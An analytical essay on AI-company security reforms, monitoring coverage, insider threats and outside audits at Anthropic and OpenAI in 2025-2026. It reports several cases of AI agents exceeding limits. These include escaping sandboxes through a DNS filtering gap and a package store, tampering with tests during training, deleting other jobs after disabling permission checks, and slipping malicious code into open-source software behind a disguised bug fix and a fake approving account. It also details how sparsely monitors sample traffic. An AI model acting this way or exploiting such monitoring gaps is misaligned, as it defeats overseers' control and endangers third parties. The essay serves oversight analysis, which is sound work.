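The exit criteria are probably the best idea in the programme. Unlike most staff at Los Alamos in 2004, a team at Anthropic knew what it had to finish. But Anthropic has not published the criteria, and it judged for itself whether each team had met them.

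Most of the results Anthropic lists are changes to tools and permissions, a kind of measure James Reason would have preferred to lectures. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, so a program can send data out only if somebody has made an exception. Internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. Engineers retired some old shared services and made unexpected activity on the company's machines easier to see.

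Anthropic also reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, but it did not say by how much, so readers can't tell how far the risk fell. For example, if 1,000 accounts had such access and a thief had a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking over any one of them in a year, the chance of losing at least one would be about 18%. Cutting the number to 900 would lower this to 16%, while cutting it to 100 would lower it to 2%.

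Anthropic later admitted that the programme did not cover evaluations, especially third-party ones. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations while they ran, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The programme may have left evaluations out because it concentrated on systems that hold weights and customer data, and a supplier's test environment normally holds neither.

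Anthropic has since asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a list of practices. These include blocking internet access by default, verifying the block before every evaluation, and phrasing limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still works if somebody has left a connection open, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated. These rules are sensible, but a tester's commitment to check the connection is weaker than having Anthropic check it too.

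### A month without changes to training tasks

In the same month, Anthropic froze part of its training system. Developers improve a model partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program scores its attempts. Each task, together with its scoring program, is called an environment. A badly built environment can teach the model to cheat, for example by tampering with a test instead of fixing the software the test is meant to check.

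By spring 2026 Anthropic was building training environments faster than it could vet them. It had also found that some training runs had accidentally scored the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to omit incriminating steps. For roughly a month, nobody could change the environments in use. One group of engineers rebuilt the underlying system while the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks.

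That is the most concrete result in Anthropic's account, although it concerns the quality of training rather than protection against theft. It suggests that the company's routine checks had been missing many faulty environments, but it does not show how many the stricter review missed. If the review caught 80% of the faulty environments, and the ones it caught made up 10% of all environments, another 2.5% were faulty and stayed in use.

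Anthropic acknowledges that some still slip through, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a similar habit among staff who use its AI coding assistant. The assistant usually asks for permission before running an unfamiliar command. Because nearly all the commands are harmless, people have become less careful, and the check seems weak against even simple attempts to disguise a bad command. Most users automatically approve code changes and simple commands.

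Anthropic also has an AI supervisor that checks at least 10% of such actions for more than 90% of employees. It raises around 10,000 flags a week. Other AI systems filter and summarize the flags, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts each week.

These passages are unusually useful because they describe the unflattering things staff do when they are busy. They also fit Diane Vaughan's account of how people get used to warnings. If a company adds more approval requests to a system like this, staff may simply approve most of them.

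### OpenAI restricts access, then stops training

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal security and sped up the work after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model that January. Under a policy called information tenting, only staff admitted to a project could learn about its sensitive algorithms or products. While the o1 model was in development, staff could discuss it in shared office space only if they knew their listeners were also on the project. OpenAI also kept some technology on computers with no outside connection, required fingerprint scans to enter some areas, and required approval for internet connections.

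OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly training on answers from OpenAI's models. Fingerprint scanners and limits on which staff know about a project cannot prevent that, because anyone with an account can collect answers. They do protect unpublished methods, which a hacker found in staff conversations in 2023.

The larger changes came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company paused research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. The company restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

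Many jobs involving Astra, a forthcoming model with strong hacking abilities, were to stay paused until teams had moved them to more secure systems. Safety research would move first. The pause gave researchers a good reason to help with the move, much as the threat to funding did at Georgia Tech. OpenAI said that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Under the August rules, a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

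The next incident came about a month later, on 20 September, when an agent in training was practising web searches on a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on OpenAI's account, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run.

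The problem was detected well, but stopping the run took about five times as long as the 30-minute limit OpenAI set in August. The alert may not have had the highest priority, in which case the limit would not have applied. Even so, this is one of the few cases where outsiders can compare a new rule with what people did, and staff seem to have hesitated to interrupt an expensive run.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the second pause in three months. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as explaining that its "safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to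 go ahead. Anthropic and its supplier Irregular had relied on the same false assumption about internet access.

Before resuming, OpenAI added two independent layers of blocks. It has also used its strongest models to attack its own training systems. The headings of OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, list some of what the models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Publishing these findings shows that OpenAI is at least looking for its own failures, though the same attacks will probably reveal more.

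### The November rules

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out rules for three stages in a model's life. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for everyday work | The model's training, automatic filters and monitoring |
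| External deployment | Customers | The model's training, filters and later investigation |

Training on the most capable models now runs without an internet connection. A central system can also stop research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself fails. 日本時事新聞 explains that the halt takes effect in the software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function. This is a good default because nobody has to remember it. But in September the slow part was apparently the decision, which the 35 seconds do not include.

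The second stage carries the greatest risk of leaks. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal Slack messages. OpenAI monitors all such use of its frontier models, looking especially for confidential data sent to unauthorized destinations. By default, employees who use its coding assistant must also run a program that refers risky actions to them for approval. Anthropic's experience suggests that many employees will approve these actions without much thought.

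Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders make the final decision to approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The group therefore appears to have less formal power over safeguards than the National Reconnaissance Office's security officials, whom the Rudman panel admired, although the group does settle disagreements about whether to publish an incident.

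OpenAI is also careful about how much it promises. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Some of OpenAI's other descriptions of its practices are no longer purely voluntary. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond what the law requires.

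Other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, also have policies that include protecting model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 11 such companies. A policy commits a company to a goal but does not show what has changed inside the company. News reports, rather than company announcements, revealed the best-known changes at Google DeepMind: slower approval of papers and long waits before departing staff can join a rival.

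### What the controls cost a researcher

Need-to-know access lets people open only the files their own project requires. If 100 researchers can all see each other's work, 4,950 pairs of them could compare notes. Dividing them into ten sealed projects of ten people leaves 450 pairs, or 9%. Most of the lost conversations would have been unproductive, but nobody can predict which ones. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI's "tents", which restrict access in this way, made some teams' work difficult, especially at first.

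Two-person approval means that a second employee must agree before anyone gets access to something sensitive. Anthropic uses it for access to model weights. The main drawback is waiting. If 200 researchers each made three requests a day and lost ten minutes on each, they would lose 500 hours a week, about the weekly hours of 12 or 13 full-time staff. The actual loss should be smaller, because people can do something else while they wait and most need the weights much less often. The approver also loses time and may not know enough about the work to judge the request.

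The benefit of a second approver depends heavily on how carefully that person reads the request. Suppose one employee in 100 would steal weights. If honest colleagues refuse every improper request, a thief needs a dishonest approver, and the chance that a randomly chosen requester and approver are both dishonest is 1 in 10,000. If honest colleagues approve half of the improper requests, the chance that a random requester is a thief and gets approval is about 1 in 200. A second signature given out of habit thus only about halves the risk.

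Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. The weights of its models take up several terabytes. Copying two terabytes would take about four and a half hours at a gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. The slower rate gives the security team time to notice a theft. It also slows researchers when they send a large dataset to a collaborator or move an experiment to another cluster. The limit does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets, because a two-page description of a training method would still get out in under a second.

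Smaller nuisances also add up. Anthropic's employees can run only approved software on their devices, which is awkward in a field where useful new tools appear often. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which takes seconds but can break their concentration.

Monitoring uses computing power, which researchers are often short of. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, although this varies a lot. With the same total computing power, a team that could run 100 experiments without monitoring could run about 83 with it (100/1.2).

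Neither company has published figures for the time its researchers lose to security controls. Managers need them because staff tend to work around controls they find unbearable. A team that waits two days for permission to use a cluster may keep a spare copy of the model somewhere easier to reach. A company can often avoid this by paying for more approvers so that it can answer requests quickly.

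### Comparing earlier accounts with later ones

Both companies had described respectable security before 2026, and those descriptions can be compared with later events. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, from 2024, explained how the company protected model weights in the systems that researchers use. It described the protections as they stood then and said they would change. In August 2026 OpenAI was still removing potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems and reducing standing privileges. The July intruders had exploited one such service, a store of software packages, to reach the internet. The Financial Times had reported strict limits on internet connections a year earlier, but those limits evidently did not close that route.

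Anthropic's February report listed ten controls, including two-person approval, hardware login keys and a ban on saving weights outside approved storage. Two months later, its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Both can be true, because two-person approval applies when somebody requests access, and an employee with standing access may not have needed to request it again. But nothing in the February list suggested that the company was about to reassign 150 engineers.

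Anthropic had at least been frank about the limits of those controls. It placed national governments' most advanced attacks out of scope, along with "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has continuing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Because this definition is based on access rather than sophistication, it covers the people who could steal the weights most easily. RAND expects systems at its third security level and above to stop insiders.

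Companies list the controls they have bought or built, but seldom disclose how many systems the controls miss or how often staff get around them. The best evidence about habits in these accounts is the automatic approvals, the dismissed warnings and the two-and-a-half-hour stop, and none of it suggests that careful behaviour has become routine.

The accounts are better evidence of effort and intention. A company is unlikely to halt its most valuable training for a week and a half just for appearances, because the delay could help its competitors. Both companies also published details that embarrassed them. But both were answering public criticism at the time, and each chose which changes to describe.

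The new defaults may outlast the attention they received. Blocking outbound traffic keeps working after engineers return to building products, as long as somebody keeps refusing exceptions. If teams get two exceptions a week, each for a reasonable-sounding purpose, and nobody removes old ones, there will be about 100 after a year. In December 2026, Anthropic's programme was eight months old and OpenAI's November rules were less than three weeks old, so neither had been tested in this way for long.

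### Confidentiality and speaking up

As companies restrict what staff may tell outsiders, they also gain more grounds for firing employees who criticize them. An employee who warns an outside expert about a danger may have to reveal confidential details to be believed, and the company may sincerely consider this a leak.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement promising never to criticize the company, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The promise mainly protected OpenAI's reputation, since an ordinary confidentiality clause would have protected its methods. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the provision. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

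The alleged leaks are harder to judge. OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. Aschenbrenner later said in an interview that his supposed leak was a document of ideas about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he thought was sensitive. He maintained that colleagues did this all the time. Academics normally share drafts this way. If his colleagues did too, OpenAI punished him for something it had tolerated in others, but it has not published its own evidence.

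A similar dispute followed in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. The three published a letter a week later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers and denied mishandling sensitive information.

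*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publish the details.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

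Either account could be right, or both partly right. If the researchers broke a clear rule, OpenAI enforced it against specialists who must have been hard to replace. Many organizations fail to do that, including the university whose best-funded laboratories had the most violations. If the rule was vague, or if managers had encouraged close contact with METR, the dismissals punished people for guessing wrong. Settling the dispute would require knowing what the policy said, what the three sent, and whether others had sent similar things without being punished. OpenAI has released none of this information, and it may have legitimate reasons to withhold some of it.

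The dismissals affect other staff regardless of who was right. The three wrote that communications about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They are not neutral witnesses, and no survey has tested the claim, but employees at Los Alamos and the CDC had similar fears when their managers asked for more reports while people were facing punishment. An OpenAI researcher who finds a weakness now has reason to wonder whether it is safe to describe it to an outside evaluator.

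OpenAI's November rules address part of this problem. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group resolves any disagreement. The company also says it investigates safeguard failures whether or not they caused harm. This is closer to a just culture than silence would be, but it does not settle what a researcher may tell an evaluator during an investigation, which was the issue in Korbak's case.

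A company could settle that fairly easily by naming someone outside the research teams to approve material for outside evaluators, requiring an answer within a day, and recording each decision. A researcher with written approval could then speak frankly without fearing for their job, and the company would have a much stronger case against anyone who had deliberately avoided asking.

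## Outside assessments of security at AI companies

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels. A company at SL3 should be able to stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and dishonest insiders, but not hackers working for a leading state. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

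Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that people like her had been warning about this for years.

A June article in The Washington Times (2024) described the security of some leading AI companies as pitiful, citing Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies and had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Staff who agree to such meetings are probably unhappier than their colleagues, so Gladstone may have heard the most negative accounts. The firm reached its conclusion before both companies' reforms, and the new ratings came after them.

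### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic disputed how the Financial Times had characterized the reviews. It said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems.

There is good reason to doubt the precision of an outside security rating, because an assessor who can't look inside the company has to rely on published policies, interviews, known incidents and whatever is visible from the internet. That is probably enough to tell SL2 from SL4, but whether a company is at SL3 or just below it could depend on a monitoring system it has never described in public.

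An outsider's limited view is a weaker reason to think the rating is too low, because outsiders miss hidden weaknesses as well as hidden defences. If the government's allegations against Georgia Tech were right, anyone who relied on the university's reported security score would have rated it too high. OpenAI's published account of its research systems did not reveal the shared service that its models exploited in July 2026.

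Anthropic's own statements also support much of the rating. Faisal quotes the company's August 2026 risk report as placing two groups "out of scope" for its safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use novel chains of zero-day exploits, which target flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic added that no leading developer, itself included, could stop such attackers, and that it was investing heavily in becoming able to do so. It presumably judged its competitors without access to their internal systems.

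Excluding insiders matters more for the rating than excluding states, because a system at SL3 should stop insiders. A company that does not claim to stop people with continuing access to its weights is not claiming to meet SL3 in full, which is roughly what Rosen said. The company may still stop some insiders, since declaring a threat out of scope only limits what it promises.

### A narrower promise and an unchanged list

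Anthropic records that on 14 May 2025 it amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy to widen the range of insider threats excluded from the security standard for its third AI Safety Level. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

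A standard that is loosened a week before it first applies is not much of a constraint, though the amendment can also be read as honesty, since a company that knows it can't stop its own engineers should say so. The blogger thezvi predicts that AI companies in general will change a risk threshold, or find some other way around it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless.

Anthropic's published list of controls is also hard to use as a measure of progress. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which reviews that report from a security specialist's point of view, lists the same ten controls on model weights that Anthropic listed in February, before its spring security programme. The controls may well cover far more systems now, but the list would not show this. In August Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. The redaction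 is reasonable because a thief could use the caveats, but it removes the information an outside assessor would most like to have.

In the August report Anthropic gave three reasons to expect that protecting weights will become harder:

- The company keeps adding computers from providers whose own security varies.
- Models are improving faster than defences, so attackers gain more from AI than defenders do.
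- Anthropic is making it harder to misuse its models through ordinary accounts, or to train a copy on their answers, and this makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

The third reason is that when a company blocks fraudulent customers, the most determined of them may try to steal the model weights from its servers instead, so the company needs to protect the weights better just to keep the risk at the same level.

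### What the monitors did not read

The August report contains two other admissions relevant to theft, although Anthropic made them while discussing how its AI models behave. Anthropic uses AI monitors to read its internal traffic. One monitor covers a quarter of the important actions by common coding agents, but the rate for most other traffic in which a model uses tools is 0.2%. According to the blog post, all the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk happened in this less-monitored traffic.

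If a monitor samples 0.2% of whole sessions, there would have to be about 350 bad sessions for it to have an even chance of sampling one. If it samples individual exchanges instead, it is much more likely to pick up part of a long session, but that part may look harmless on its own.

Anthropic's second admission is that it did not log one employee's use of AI. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents.

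Staff discovered these agents only because the jobs disappeared. If an agent, or a person using one, had copied files from the cluster instead, nothing would have gone missing to alert them. Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

### What different assessors can see

METR has had more access to Anthropic than RAND reportedly had. For a review published in May, METR (2026) used non-public material from Anthropic to examine the company's February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this claim.

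METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

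Neither review rated protection against theft. But monitoring also helps catch thieves, and in this case an assessor thought less of a company's monitoring after seeing more. One example can't show that RAND would have lowered its rating if Anthropic had given it access, but it is a reason not to assume that RAND would have raised it.

Anthropic and OpenAI now let some outsiders work inside their companies. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes Anthropic's terms, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reported a third arrangement, from the White House, under which six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors.

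| Assessor | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, as reported in December 2026 | No internal systems, according to Anthropic | Unclear |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
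| Auditors promised to the White House by 31 December 2026 | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. METR's position is somewhat weaker, because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. Still, people who stay for months can notice things that a company would never think to document, such as engineers who approve every request. This arrangement is the closest any outsider has come to observing security culture at an AI company in the way that Huising observed safety staff at a university. However, four of the groups mostly study how models behave, and a person who is good at detecting deception in a model may not notice a badly configured server.

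The White House auditors could fill that gap, but companies must hire them by 31 December, a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. Companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone knows what the auditors have to check. Companies will also pay the auditors, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the contract some reason to be lenient. The commitments are voluntary, and the value of the audits will depend heavily on whether the standards cover the theft of model weights at all.

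Inspectors of laboratories that work with select agents can arrive unannounced, and their programme can suspend a laboratory's registration. No outside assessor of an AI company yet has both powers.

A redacted assessment can still be useful. In a pilot study, METR examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could operate outside their developers' control. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no company's redactions removed anything important to METR's conclusions. A security assessor could publish a similar statement with its rating. The public would then know whether the hidden evidence supported the rating, and the report would reveal very little to a thief.

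Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes rules on choosing outside reviewers and on their access. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, can request an outside review of a risk report. It had not requested one at the time of the August report, and thezvi thought it should request one for at least the next report.

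### Assessors as a source of risk

Outside assessors can also cause harm, as in the case of Anthropic's supplier Irregular. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar problem in July 2026. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with their normal safeguards off and internet access deliberately provided. In ten of these runs, models acted against real targets on their own initiative. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

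In the most serious case, the model tried to insert malicious code into free software that other people use. It picked the wrong project, registered accounts through an anonymity network, hid the malicious code inside a real bug fix, and used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its August report.

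These were failures of containment, not thefts. But an organization that tests models with their safeguards off has something a thief would want, and RAND's rating of the developer doesn't cover the tester. The assessor's own security therefore needs assessing too, at least for the computers on which it runs the models.

### Testing a rating by attack

RAND defines its security levels by the resources behind an attack, so a company could test its claim to security level 3 (SL3) by paying for an attack at that level. It would place a worthless file in the same storage as its model weights, then give ten experienced professionals several months and up to $1 million to steal it. The company would tell very few people about the test.

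A successful theft would be strong evidence against the rating, but a failed attempt would be much weaker evidence for it. If three such teams failed, the company could say with 95% confidence only that a team's chance of success was below 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). After ten failures, the bound would still be 26%. Each attempt would also give the defenders a list of weaknesses to fix, which may be more useful to them than the bound.

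OpenAI's security has already had an unplanned test, a break-in reported by CBS News in which three Hacktron researchers reached the company's internal code in less than 72 hours. That is about nine days of one person's work, within the several weeks that RAND allows an attacker at SL2. The researchers did not go after model weights, which OpenAI may protect much better, and one success does not mean that most such attempts would succeed. But the code contains unpublished methods, and the break-in suggests that it was easier to reach than an SL3 rating would imply.

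Tests become impractical at higher security levels. An SL4 attack involves 100 people working for a year with a state's resources, so a company would need an intelligence agency to take part in the test. Rosen wants closer government involvement for a related reason. She argues that the companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialist help, Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Nobody is likely to rehearse an SL5 attack with 1,000 people and $1 billion, so companies will have to support any claim to have reached that level with argument rather than a full-scale test.

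The companies have begun hiring people who have worked in intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. In the same article, the chief executive of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence about economic espionage, says that states target large technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider profits from that belief, but the hiring suggests that the AI companies share it. Former intelligence officers will know how spies recruit staff, but researchers may not listen to them, a problem the weapons laboratories had with their own security staff.

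### Is anything short of SL5 worth having?

Some safety researchers argue that most of the benefit of protecting weights comes only at SL5, and that companies do not plan to reach it. They reason that the few states that most want the best models also have the computers to use them. If the weights are valuable enough, such a state will assign its best people to stealing them, and a defence that stops everyone else would achieve little.

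How much SL4 helps depends on how readily a state escalates. Suppose there is a 50% chance each year that a leading state tries to steal a company's weights. Assume, for simplicity, that each level always stops the attackers it is meant to stop and never stops stronger ones. At SL3, the company has a 50% chance of losing its weights each year. At SL4, it loses them only if the state follows a failed standard operation with a top-priority one. If the state does so nine times in ten, the risk falls only to 45%, and nearly all the benefit comes only at SL5. If it does so twice in ten, the risk falls to 10%, and SL4 provides four-fifths of the benefit.

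Nobody outside an intelligence service knows which figure is closer. There are reasons to doubt the higher one today. Even the largest state can run only a few operations with 1,000 people, and it also has weapons programmes and foreign governments to target. A state can also turn to a less protected company whose model is nearly as good. This spares the better-defended company but doesn't protect the rest of the world, so a common minimum standard of security across the industry would be worth more than excellent security at one company. The higher figure becomes more plausible as models become more useful for war.

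The argument also leaves out attackers other than leading states. Criminals, terrorists and disgruntled employees could do serious harm with a stolen model that has lost its safeguards, and SL3 is meant to stop many of them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have fully reached SL3, so both could still gain protection against these attackers.

The complaint about planning is harder to answer, because a company can't reach SL5 in the month it finishes a dangerous model. It would need different hardware, buildings and staff rules, and a spy who joined years earlier would already be inside. Companies' published goals are lower than SL5. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4. That recommendation is also much weaker than a plan with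 dates.

### Whether protection is worth its price

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that protecting weights is feasible and worthwhile. The case for feasibility is reasonably good up to SL3 or SL4. Weights are large, and a company can keep them in a few places and limit how fast data leaves. None of this requires a new invention. The case is much weaker for SL5, where RAND is cautious, and for algorithmic secrets, which a researcher can memorize.

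Whether stricter security is worth slower research depends partly on how likely people think a theft is. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. If stricter security slows its research by 10%, it loses 1.2 months of progress a year. The company would break even if the measures cut the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points (1.2/6). That would be an easy decision if the chance of theft were 50%, but managers who think it is 10% would refuse.

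This calculation leaves out the people a thief might harm with the model. They benefit from the company's precautions but pay nothing for them, so a company that considers only its lead will buy too little security. This is the best argument for the position of Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, who told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A rule covering every American company would also remove the fear of falling behind domestic competitors, though not foreign ones.

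The fear of slower research is well founded. Rosen proposes isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers, and restricting what employees can see, and Mehta notes that such measures could slow the improvement of models. However, some of this slowdown would now happen anyway. OpenAI trains its most capable models without an internet connection so that they can't escape, and the same barrier makes it harder for a thief to extract the weights. Restrictions on what staff can see are different because they keep colleagues from exchanging ideas, and no company has managed to measure that loss.

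### Secrecy and scrutiny

Others worry that tighter security will leave fewer people able to notice that a company is doing something dangerous. For example, if each person who knows about a project has a 2% chance of spotting a particular danger and speaking up, 100 people will catch it about 87% of the time, while ten will catch it about 18% of the time. Security also gives managers a respectable reason to withhold embarrassing facts. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, describes companies that cited trade secrets when negotiating with evaluators, and outsiders cannot check which secrets were real.

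Embedded evaluators partly solve the problem of outside assessment because they can see what the public can't. They add few people to those who could steal something. If one insider in 1,000 is a thief, adding six evaluators raises the chance of having a thief by at most 0.6 percentage points. But evaluators need to see across compartments to be useful, which makes each of them a better target for a spy than an ordinary researcher.

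The conflict is sharper at SL5, where the rules that RAND's researchers propose for algorithmic secrets forbid anyone to belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. An evaluator who followed that rule could never compare two secret projects, and would miss any danger that arose from combining them. A company could place a separate evaluator in each compartment and let them exchange only conclusions, but this would lose information. It could instead exempt a few people from the rule and watch them closely, but this would create the kind of insider that SL5 is supposed to prevent.
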